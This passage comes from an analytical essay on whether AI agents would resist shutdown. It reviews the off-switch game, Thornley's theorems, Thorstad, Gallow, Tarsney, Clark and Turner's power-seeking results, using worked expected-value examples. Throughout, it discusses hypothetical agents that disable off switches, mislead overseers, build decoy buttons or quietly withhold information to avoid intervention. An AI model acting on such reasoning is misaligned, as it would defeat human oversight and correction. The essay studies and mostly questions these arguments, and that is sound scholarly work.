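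If one of the first five premises is false of a system, the argument gives no reason to expect that system to resist. The system might still resist for some other reason, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

The coffee robot treats the human as a hazard. In the model, p is the same whether the human wants the coffee or is trying to stop the robot from spilling it on a laptop. The off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, changes this and gives the robot a reason to leave its switch alone. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, but doesn't know how good its plan is. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

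Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Because waiting has the highest expected value, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if it could easily disable it.

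Waiting helps because the human's choice carries information. If the human pressed the switch at random, with probability one half, waiting would be worth half of −0.2, or −0.1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is already certain of the plan's value, it learns nothing by waiting.

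Human error makes waiting less valuable. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − q) − 0.8q, or 0.6 − 1.4q. At an error rate of 10%, this is 0.46, so the robot still waits. Above about 43%, the robot does better to switch itself off.

Human errors can lead a more confident robot to a more worrying choice, which is to act without permission. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is now worth 0.7, and waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.1q, where q is the human's error rate. Acting at once is therefore better if the human errs more than about 18% of the time. Sometimes people would want the robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and argue that it shouldn't offer its passenger a way to turn it off.

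People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by having the human allow a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 1, the human allows the good plan about 73% of the time and the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting is worth about 0.34 to the unsure robot, which waits. It is worth about 0.63 to the confident robot, which goes ahead because that is worth 0.7. The same human controls only the unsure robot because the two robots have different beliefs.

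Designers can't fix this by making robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether the human presses the switch, which they note is a limitation. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

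Later papers changed the assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the human's rationality may be limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot not to disable its switch.

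*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects, first, that an AI agent may not value learning what people want. The off-switch game resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under that theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides, provided it is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. But designers might prefer a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it. The standard rule also takes so much computation that real agents may only approximate it, and an agent that suspects it will update badly can have reason to refuse even free information.

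In his second objection, the agent can value learning, but the human may give the wrong signal. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If he asks first, Alice approves in the 90% of cases where she would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking at once.

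Now suppose that Alice's answer is wrong with a small probability ε, because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob could also listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it. Good's theorem allows this because it concerns the value of information, not obedience to whoever provides it.

One reply is that Rob is behaving sensibly. At an error rate of 1.2%, only about one "no" in ten is a mistake, but missing a booking that Alice would have liked loses her 45 on average, while making one that she dislikes loses her only 5. That is fine if Rob's beliefs about Alice are reasonable, but Neth points out that they might not be. Making the robot uncertain was meant to spare designers the impossible job of specifying exactly what people want. If people can send misleading signals, designers have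 to give the robot good starting beliefs instead, which may be just as hard. Mistakes can also be much worse than an unwanted hotel booking. In Neth's other example, a robot is confident enough to turn the sky orange permanently as a side effect of stopping climate change.

Neth has a good case against the claim that uncertainty guarantees obedience. But he doesn't estimate how often real agents would disobey, and he assumes for the sake of argument that it makes sense to describe AI agents as following decision rules. So he gives no support to the training premise of the coffee argument.

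### Thornley's theorems

Thornley looks for conditions under which an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, without assuming that the agent attaches a number to each outcome. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In the setting of his first theorem, the choice among these actions affects only the probability of shutdown.

The theorem has six conditions, and most sound harmless. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better. It doesn't mind shifting probability between outcomes it is indifferent about. It thinks at least one step ahead. The last condition, which Thornley calls Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation,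 is that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press. Suppose interfering lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The agent's chance of getting the outcome it prefers then rises from 50% to 90%, and it sees no drawback, so it interferes. An agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it, for the same reason. In the coffee model's terms, Thornley's choice of setting makes c equal to 0, and his last condition makes w equal to 0.

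A second theorem is about how often agents have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers to discover more of them. It could discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must prefer a long life with 5 facts to that same short life. In at least 30 pairs, it prefers one life to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

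Thornley's third theorem is about how much an agent would give up to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. If it cares only about facts, it would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more. Thornley leaves open whether people can make interference require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept, which he says is the key question for anyone relying on impatience.

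Training the agent to dislike interfering with its button would make w greater than 0, but Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on this obvious solution. The dislike might be too narrow, so an agent trained not to block the button might still mislead the people who press it, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. The dislike might also be too weak, holding during training but failing when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity, as it did in the coffee model when the coffee's value doubled. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either problem. This is a strong reason not to be confident that an agent is safe, but a weaker reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

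### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's first theorem but doubts that it describes the situation people are worried about. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The dog has one preference when left to himself and another when someone asks him to stop. Thorstad argues that the theorem covers only the first kind of preference, because nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down.

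He adds a step in which a human can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's beliefs because it is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues. In an invented example, an agent values its work at 1 if all goes well and −100 if it causes a disaster, and it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, so the expected value of carrying on is about 0.9. People would always ask it to stop before a disaster, and would also ask in 1% of harmless cases. A request therefore raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to about 9%, and the expected value of carrying on falls to about −8. The agent now prefers shutdown, even if it doesn't mind interfering with the button.

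The request can also change what the agent prefers. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, it will view interfering with a button differently once someone has asked it to shut down. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so Thornley's theorem no longer applies to it.

Neither change helps with Russell's coffee robot. A disaster for people doesn't lower that robot's payoff as long as the coffee arrives, so it learns from a shutdown request only that p has gone up. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the value of leaving the human alone falls to 0.1, while disabling the human is still worth 0.99. A request that stops an agent with some concern for people therefore gives the coffee robot a stronger reason to resist.

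Thorstad recognises that his reply depends on what the agent cares about. Defenders of the argument could answer by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or care little about them, even after an emphatic warning. But he says they would have to state and defend that assumption, and that Thornley's evidence supports a much weaker claim. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an agent that always does what people want, but an agent can fall short of that without being a threat to them. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which won't eat him even though it doesn't always do what he wants.

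The dog comparison shows that imperfect obedience needn't lead to disaster, but people know dogs well and have had much less time to learn about AI agents. Thorstad's added step also begins with a request, but an agent might act earlier and keep people from finding out that they should make one. An agent that cares only about its task would not want to hear from people, unlike the agent in the off-switch game, which values what they know.

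The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants to know what it would take to be sure that an agent will allow shutdown, so a safeguard that might fail isn't enough for him. Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect agents to resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which requires more than showing that they might. He also thinks that a mistaken answer can be expensive. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one example that Thorstad discusses, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An agent trained this way chooses between the short and long games at random, even when the long game offers far more coins.

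## From "useful for the goal" to "will be pursued"

Bostrom intends his instrumental convergence thesis to hold even for agents whose final goals nobody knows. He argues that because things such as survival and resources would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and he doubts that the second follows from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

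Even an agent without scruples may not pursue something that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. People who discuss AI risk often say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain resources. As Gallow notes, this can mean either that resources would be useful to the machine if it had them, or that trying to get them is its best option. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second lets us predict what the machine will do.

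Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources at so little cost that the difference hardly matters. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low assumes something about its desires. His answer seems half right. A more capable machine does need less time and energy to earn the same money, and wasting either is bad for most goals. But greater ability doesn't reduce the cost of theft to an agent that objects to stealing.

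The inference is still common. *The basic AI drives* is from 2008, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still expects AI agents to have self-preservation goals mainly because such goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The paper also mentions two ways a machine could get a survival goal that don't depend on this inference. Someone who would be happy to see AI replace humanity might deliberately give it that goal, and a well-meaning person might do so to make it more human-like.

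### An agent with more than one goal

Thorstad writes out the usual argument for shutdown resistance in three lines, which he labels AIC for "Argument from Instrumental Convergence":

- **AIC-1.** For a wide range of final goals and situations, agents would increase their chances of achieving the goal by preserving themselves.
- **AIC-2.** So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with that goal are likely to pursue self-preservation.
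- **AIC-3.** So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with that goal are likely to avoid shutdown.

The step from AIC-2 to AIC-3 is small, because avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation. The step from AIC-1 to AIC-2 is the problem, because AIC-1 is about one goal at a time, while an agent with several goals has to act on all of them together.

Suppose an office agent cares about finishing a report and about following instructions, and its user tells it to shut down. If it stays on, it has a 90% chance of finishing the report. If finishing is worth 1 to the agent and obeying is worth 2, staying on is worth 0.9 and shutting down is worth 2, so it shuts down. If obeying is worth only 0.5, it stays on. AIC-1 is true of the report in both cases, since an agent that is off can't finish it. The agent's choice depends on how much it values obeying relative to finishing,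 which AIC-1 doesn't specify.

Thorstad repairs AIC-1 by replacing its single goal with a set of goals. The revised claim is that, for a wide range of goal sets, self-preservation would help the agent achieve the set as a whole. This leads more naturally to AIC-2 but is much harder to support, because it needs a rule for balancing conflicting goals and some reason to think that goals such as respect for human preferences will be absent or weak. The assumption that such goals will be absent or weak is the goal premise in the reconstruction of the coffee argument.

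As a defender might answer, an agent that is off can't follow instructions, so survival also helps an agent obey nearly every instruction except the instruction to shut down.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its goals. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that, unless its makers design them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He thinks people could reasonably dispute both assumptions.

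In Gallow's model, a world is a complete way that things could turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number for how much Sia likes it. These numbers are drawn at random. The average is the same for every world, a world's number is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and each world's number is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow allows Sia to care about what it did as well as what came of it, so two different acts never lead to exactly the same world.

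If Sia's only options are to disable the off switch or leave it alone, Sia is equally likely to favour either one. Every set of desires that favours disabling the switch has a mirror image that favours leaving it alone, and the random draw of desires is as likely to produce one as the other. This is true however useful a working or disabled switch might look to us.

With three or more options, some become more likely than others. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If the four values come from the same bell curve, Sia picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and A or B about 35% of the time each. The coin toss's value is an average of two numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme, so the toss is less often the best or the worst option. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In his own example with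 three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with three options each must have at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%.

Sia is also biased, sometimes strongly, towards choices that lead to more choices. Imagine ten prizes, offered one a day. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Each prize is equally likely to be the one it likes best, so it waits on the first day with probability 90%.

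Sia's third bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose B. There are three possible endings: it keeps its desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets B. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia now likes best, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

Only the last of these biases is on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning, and the biases he does find sometimes work against them. His best example is a form of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with pulling the trigger. Gallow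 argues that if Sia picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, its bias towards further choices will therefore probably lead it to risk death. Better reasoning might also leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it would decide once it was smarter.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. So even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that wouldn't make extermination likely.

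A reader of the draft objected that none of this tests what people usually mean by instrumental convergence, because two complete plans may be equally likely to be better even if nearly all of the *best* plans begin by building better tools. For example, suppose Sia has ten moves to set a dial that starts at 0, and wants it to finish as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each move can shift the dial by 0.01 in either direction or leave it alone. Sia can also spend the first move building a tool that makes each of the remaining nine shifts ten times as large. Sia can move the dial at most 0.1 from the middle without the tool, and 0.9 with it. Building the tool is strictly better for 85% of the possible targets.

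Gallow's assumptions give a different answer. He gives every complete sequence of moves its own value, unrelated to the others. Each of the four possible first moves (up, down, leave it, build) is followed by equally many sequences, so Sia builds the tool only 25% of the time. The difference is entirely due to whether an agent that likes one outcome also tends to like similar outcomes. Real goals usually work like that. Someone who wants coffee in a blue cup probably won't mind a green one. Gallow's random draw is therefore a poor model of the goals engineers are likely to produce, and his negative result is weaker than it looks.

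But this reply makes the thesis depend on what agents want, and the thesis was supposed to hold without that knowledge. Gallow answered the reader that an agent would be biased towards power-seeking plans because there are more of them, and against them because they are less predictable. He said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. He concludes that people need to investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have, if any.

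### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is more truth in the thesis than Gallow allows. His agents also have random preferences, but only over final outcomes, which they reach through a tree of decisions and chance events. The random draw treats all outcomes alike and allows any pattern of preferences except valuing every outcome equally. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

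Suppose position 1 lets an agent do everything it could do in position 2, and more. Position 1 can't be worse for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and it is better for some preferences, so an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose it. Now suppose position 1 also lets the agent improve on anything it could do in position 2 by making any outcome it prefers slightly more likely. Then the agent is practically certain to choose position 1, and would take at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to giving this advantage, though he admits that this is an idealization.

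Survival fits the model well. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one distribution of outcomes is open to it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same distribution by doing nothing, and it also has other options. On Tarsney's definition, then, survival nearly always gives an agent more power than destruction does.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about how an outcome came about. Sia might prefer surviving and then doing nothing to having died, or the reverse, even if both lead to the same outcome. Tarsney's agent would be indifferent between them. Tarsney's assumption seems more natural for a robot that only wants coffee, but it doesn't suit an agent that cares whether it obeyed.

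Resisting shutdown also gains an AI some options and loses it others. A robot that locks its owner out of the control room, for example, can't get the outcome in which the owner walks in and calmly switches it off. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and that real options will rarely, if ever, have the neat relationship his strongest results require.

He therefore looks for a looser measure of power, based on how wide an agent's range of options is and not on which outcomes it includes. One such measure does make the more powerful position the likelier choice, but it leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do the job, using a pair of positions like these:

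| With four possible outcomes | Agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally | Agent that likes one outcome and is indifferent among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome; chance picks equally among the other three | gets an outcome it likes with probability 1 | gets its favourite with probability 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to probability 1/2; the others have 1/6 each | gets an outcome it likes with probability 5/6 | gets its favourite with probability 1/2 |

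The agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the outcome it hates, while the one that is hard to please does better by raising the chance of its favourite. We can't say which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know which kind of preferences is more common, and if we knew that, we would no longer be ignorant of the agent's goals.

The thesis is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would find such a chance attractive. If future AI agents instead have rivals of similar strength, and seizing power is risky and means giving up other things they value, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

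Tarsney leaves two further questions open. The first is whether an agent might dislike seeking power, whatever it would gain by it. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, a dislike of power is no more likely than a liking for it, so the general tendency to seek power could survive. But developers will presumably try to train in the dislike. The second is whether gaining power means taking it from somebody else. His counterexample is a group of friends so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings on a shared pizza, so each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks power must be at least partly competitive.

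### Promoting a goal and keeping it

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers probabilistic accounts, which explain promotion in terms of the chance of success, and accounts based on how well an act fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence. If a robot delivers the coffee with probability 0 when it stands still, 0.95 when it sets off, and 0.99 when it disables a human first, then both ways of setting off promote delivery compared with standing still. So knowing that an act promotes the goal doesn't tell us that the agent will choose it. The best reply is that some agents don't need the concept. An agent that maximizes expected value, like the one in the coffee model or in Tarsney's trees, compares 0.95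 with 0.99, subtracts any downsides, and picks the act with the higher result. This answers Sharadin only for agents that choose this way, and people have to find out whether a given system does.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals because keeping them makes it better at achieving them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer gives up paperclips and takes up stamps. Until the change, it can do everything its goal requires. After the change, paperclips are no longer its goal, so it isn't irrational to make none. It never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader replied that the machines to worry about care about their goal in the way that Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and suspected that the dispute was only about the word "goal".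 This reply is strong if the machine chooses by predicting consequences. Before the change, it can predict that taking up stamps will lead to fewer paperclips, and it judges the change by the goal it has now. Gallow's Sia judges a change of desires in the same way. Southan and colleagues may still be right that rationality alone doesn't forbid the change. Their argument also doesn't affect the coffee robot's motive for survival, because shutdown would stop the robot from fetching coffee without changing its goal.

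### Clark's attempt to do without random goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to derive the incentive for each goal separately, so that the result doesn't depend on how goals are drawn at random. He considers an agent whose goal takes time, and which people can switch off or redirect before it finishes. Let X be how much the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when they do. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL. If X is 100, v is 5% and L is 80, it expects 96. If v falls to 2%, it expects 98.4. Whatever its goal, the agent expects to achieve more when people are less likely to intervene.

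This avoids the dispute about random desires, but only under several conditions. The goal must not inherently require people to exist and do well. Everything else people contribute, such as electricity and repairs, must stay the same, and so must the harm an average intervention does to the goal. Most importantly, the agent must place no value on interventions as corrections. Clark accepts that the claim is nearly true by definition under these conditions.

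The condition about corrections can easily fail. If the agent in the example has a 10% chance of making a mistake that would lose it all 100, and overseers catch half of such mistakes in time, they save it 5 on average. It loses an average of 4 to their other interventions, so it is better off with overseers than without them. It can be completely certain of its goal and still want people to watch over it. Clark recognises this, and adds that agents uncertain about their goals may also prefer to defer to people, as in the off-switch game.

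Even when all the conditions hold, he claims to have found only an incentive. The agent could comply, make itself so useful that people wouldn't want to switch it off, influence their reasons for switching it off, or try to remove their ability to intervene. Suppose that in the original example a failed attempt to remove that ability would leave the agent with nothing. Complying is worth 96 and success is worth 100, so even if the attempt itself uses no resources, it is better than complying only if its chance of success is above 96%. If success would also cut off electricity and repairs worth more than 4 to the agent, complying is better even when the attempt is sure to succeed.

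Clark notes that employees and companies are in a similar position. They almost never try to eliminate the people who have power over them, but they do lobby, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace. An agent that sees oversight purely as a hindrance may therefore be more likely to use quiet influence than violence. These arguments support a firmer version of Bostrom's claim that certain subgoals are useful, with its conditions stated, but they don't show that agents will pursue those subgoals.

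### Amodei's criticism

In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, criticised the classic reasoning for treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. He thinks one of its most important hidden assumptions is that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. He still offers what he considers a more moderate and more robust case for taking power-seeking seriously.

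His criticism has the same target as Thorstad's bank robbery example, but it also concerns how a model arrives at its actions. In an online debate about the essay, one of its defenders described an agent trained to write software. The agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program and still write the program, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. Human experts often work like this, acting on trained habits without calculating the consequences of every option. The defender admitted that people also do things that need a great deal of planning towards a goal, such as landing on the Moon.

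A critic of the essay replied that instrumental convergence already describes economics, markets, biology and computer security, where actors with very different aims compete for resources and protect what they have, so it isn't speculation about AI. On this view, the mild behaviour of present systems shows only that they aren't yet very powerful. The critic added that if somebody builds a capable AI that doesn't seek power, somebody else can probably build a stronger one that does.

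Markets and biology are good evidence that competition can produce this behaviour, but much of it comes about through selection. Companies that run out of money close, and animals that don't avoid predators leave fewer young. A rabbit runs from a fox without reasoning that it must survive to achieve its other goals. So these examples give limited support to the idea that a machine with an arbitrary goal will reason that it needs to survive. They do suggest that AI agents could come to protect themselves, whatever their goals, if something selects for it. Developers might unintentionally select for shutdown resistance by rewarding an agent for finishing its task by any means. Penalising every sign of resistance would select against it, at least in the cases developers can detect.

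## Which goals training produces

The coffee-robot argument assumes that an agent gives obedience too little weight (the goal premise) and that real training methods produce such agents (the training premise). Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on either premise by counting possible goals. They reason that if most possible goals give a system reason to stay on, a system whose goal is unknown probably has such a reason too. Gallow's analysis of random desires gave this idea little support, but the best-known theorems in its favour use a different method of counting.

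### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether people worry about power-seeking machines only because they tend to see machines as human. They took a Markov decision process without a reward function and worked out which actions would be best under most possible reward functions.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could get on average if it acted perfectly from a given state s:

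POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience, since a reward one step later counts γ times as much. V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get under R starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets that whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step. Without it, power would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

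Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a hall, from which it can go to any of three rooms and stay there permanently. The reward for each place is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If shutdown has reward r, the robot gets r at every step there, for a total of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2, so shutdown's power is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can pick the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4, so the hall has more power than shutdown.

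A very patient robot chooses based only on where it ends up. It can settle in four places, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case in four. A robot with no patience compares shutdown only with the hall itself and picks shutdown half the time.

The theorem doesn't need random numbers. Take any four different rewards, say 5, 3, 2 and 1, and shuffle them among the four places. Of the 24 arrangements, 6 put the 5 at shutdown and 18 put it in one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing shuffled versions of a reward function in this way. One option is better for most reward functions if, whichever reward function you start with, at least as many of its shuffled versions make that option better as make it worse. They prove that, for agents that maximize their average reward in the long run, ending up somewhere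 else is better in this sense than ending up in any one particular dead end. These models usually represent shutdown as a dead end, so such agents tend to avoid it.

The original proof guarantees that at least half of the reward functions it considers favor keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise that minimum to three-quarters for the first paper's small example environment. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for the player to die immediately.

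The theorem's implications for machines are less clear. Turner and colleagues write that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". But in the corridor example, nobody tries to deactivate the robot, and shutdown is a place it can enter by itself. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others, and that their results cover only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because they define power as an average, which a few very large rewards can raise.

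The voting also counts every shuffled reward function equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent that has it. Turner and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose designers who want the corridor robot to prefer shutdown have a 90% chance of succeeding, and all 24 arrangements are equally likely if they fail. The robot then prefers shutdown with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%. The theorem still holds, because the robot would prefer staying on under 18 of the 24 arrangements, but anyone who used it to predict this robot's choice would usually be wrong.

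Thorstad makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a very different person, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning the numbers rank a crime highest, but he is no more likely to commit one.

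### Dreamland

Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and all it does there is something like counting sheep.

If Dreamland has seven states, the corridor robot can settle in ten places, seven of them in Dreamland. With the same random rewards as before, it goes to Dreamland in seven cases out of ten, and it would go there more often if Dreamland were bigger.

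Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would go off to count sheep, in which case engineers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the seven states are similar and value them similarly. He rightly has sympathy for the second answer, since a robot that wants coffee would find none in any of the seven states.

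But if the seven states count as one, the probability that the robot chooses Dreamland goes back to 1/4. And if similar states count as one, perhaps the three rooms should too, since a robot might not care which of them it is in. That leaves two options and a probability of 1/2. The probability has gone from 7/10 to 1/4 to 1/2 only because the situation was divided into states differently.

To divide the outcomes correctly, we have to know which differences matter to the agent, and so something about its goals. Counting outcomes was supposed to make this unnecessary. A defender can say that staying on leads to outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as making coffee, proofs or paperclips, whereas the differences between seven ways of counting sheep don't. This seems right for most goals anyone would give a machine, but it is still an assumption about goals. Tarsney points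 out that results that depend heavily on such assumptions give instrumental convergence only limited support.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner's later work distinguishes the theorems from claims about real systems. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal behaviour as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents and discusses the behaviour that real systems learn in a separate chapter. In the same year he argued that reward changes an agent's parameters during training but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to pursue reward.

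Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, cite this argument as one reason why the earlier theorems don't immediately apply to trained agents. Another reason is that training shapes an agent's goals, so they are not a random draw from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

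Suppose a robot was trained in one building and is now in another, where it can shut itself down or visit three rooms as often as it likes. It has never done any of these things, so every way of assigning rewards to them fits its training equally well. Take an assignment that makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the first room. The robot now does better by staying on, because it can collect the high reward in the first room repeatedly, whereas it could collect it from shutdown only once. The same swap works for the other two rooms. Each goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched with three that fit the training equally well and favour staying on.

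With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour staying on, which is 75% for three rooms and 99% for 99. This requires the robot to be patient enough to value repeated visits to a room more than a single visit to shutdown. If it first reaches a room on its third step and can return every second step after that, its visits are worth γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ and so on, which is more than the visit to shutdown once γ is above about 0.71.

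Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask others to investigate how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that its rewards are never negative, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Their result depends most on the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely, and their own example counts against that assumption.

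In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Two simple goals fit this training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. So correct rewards in training didn't prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. But the agent ran to the end because it carried over a simple pattern from training. If its goal in the new levels had been random, it would have been just as likely to head anywhere else.

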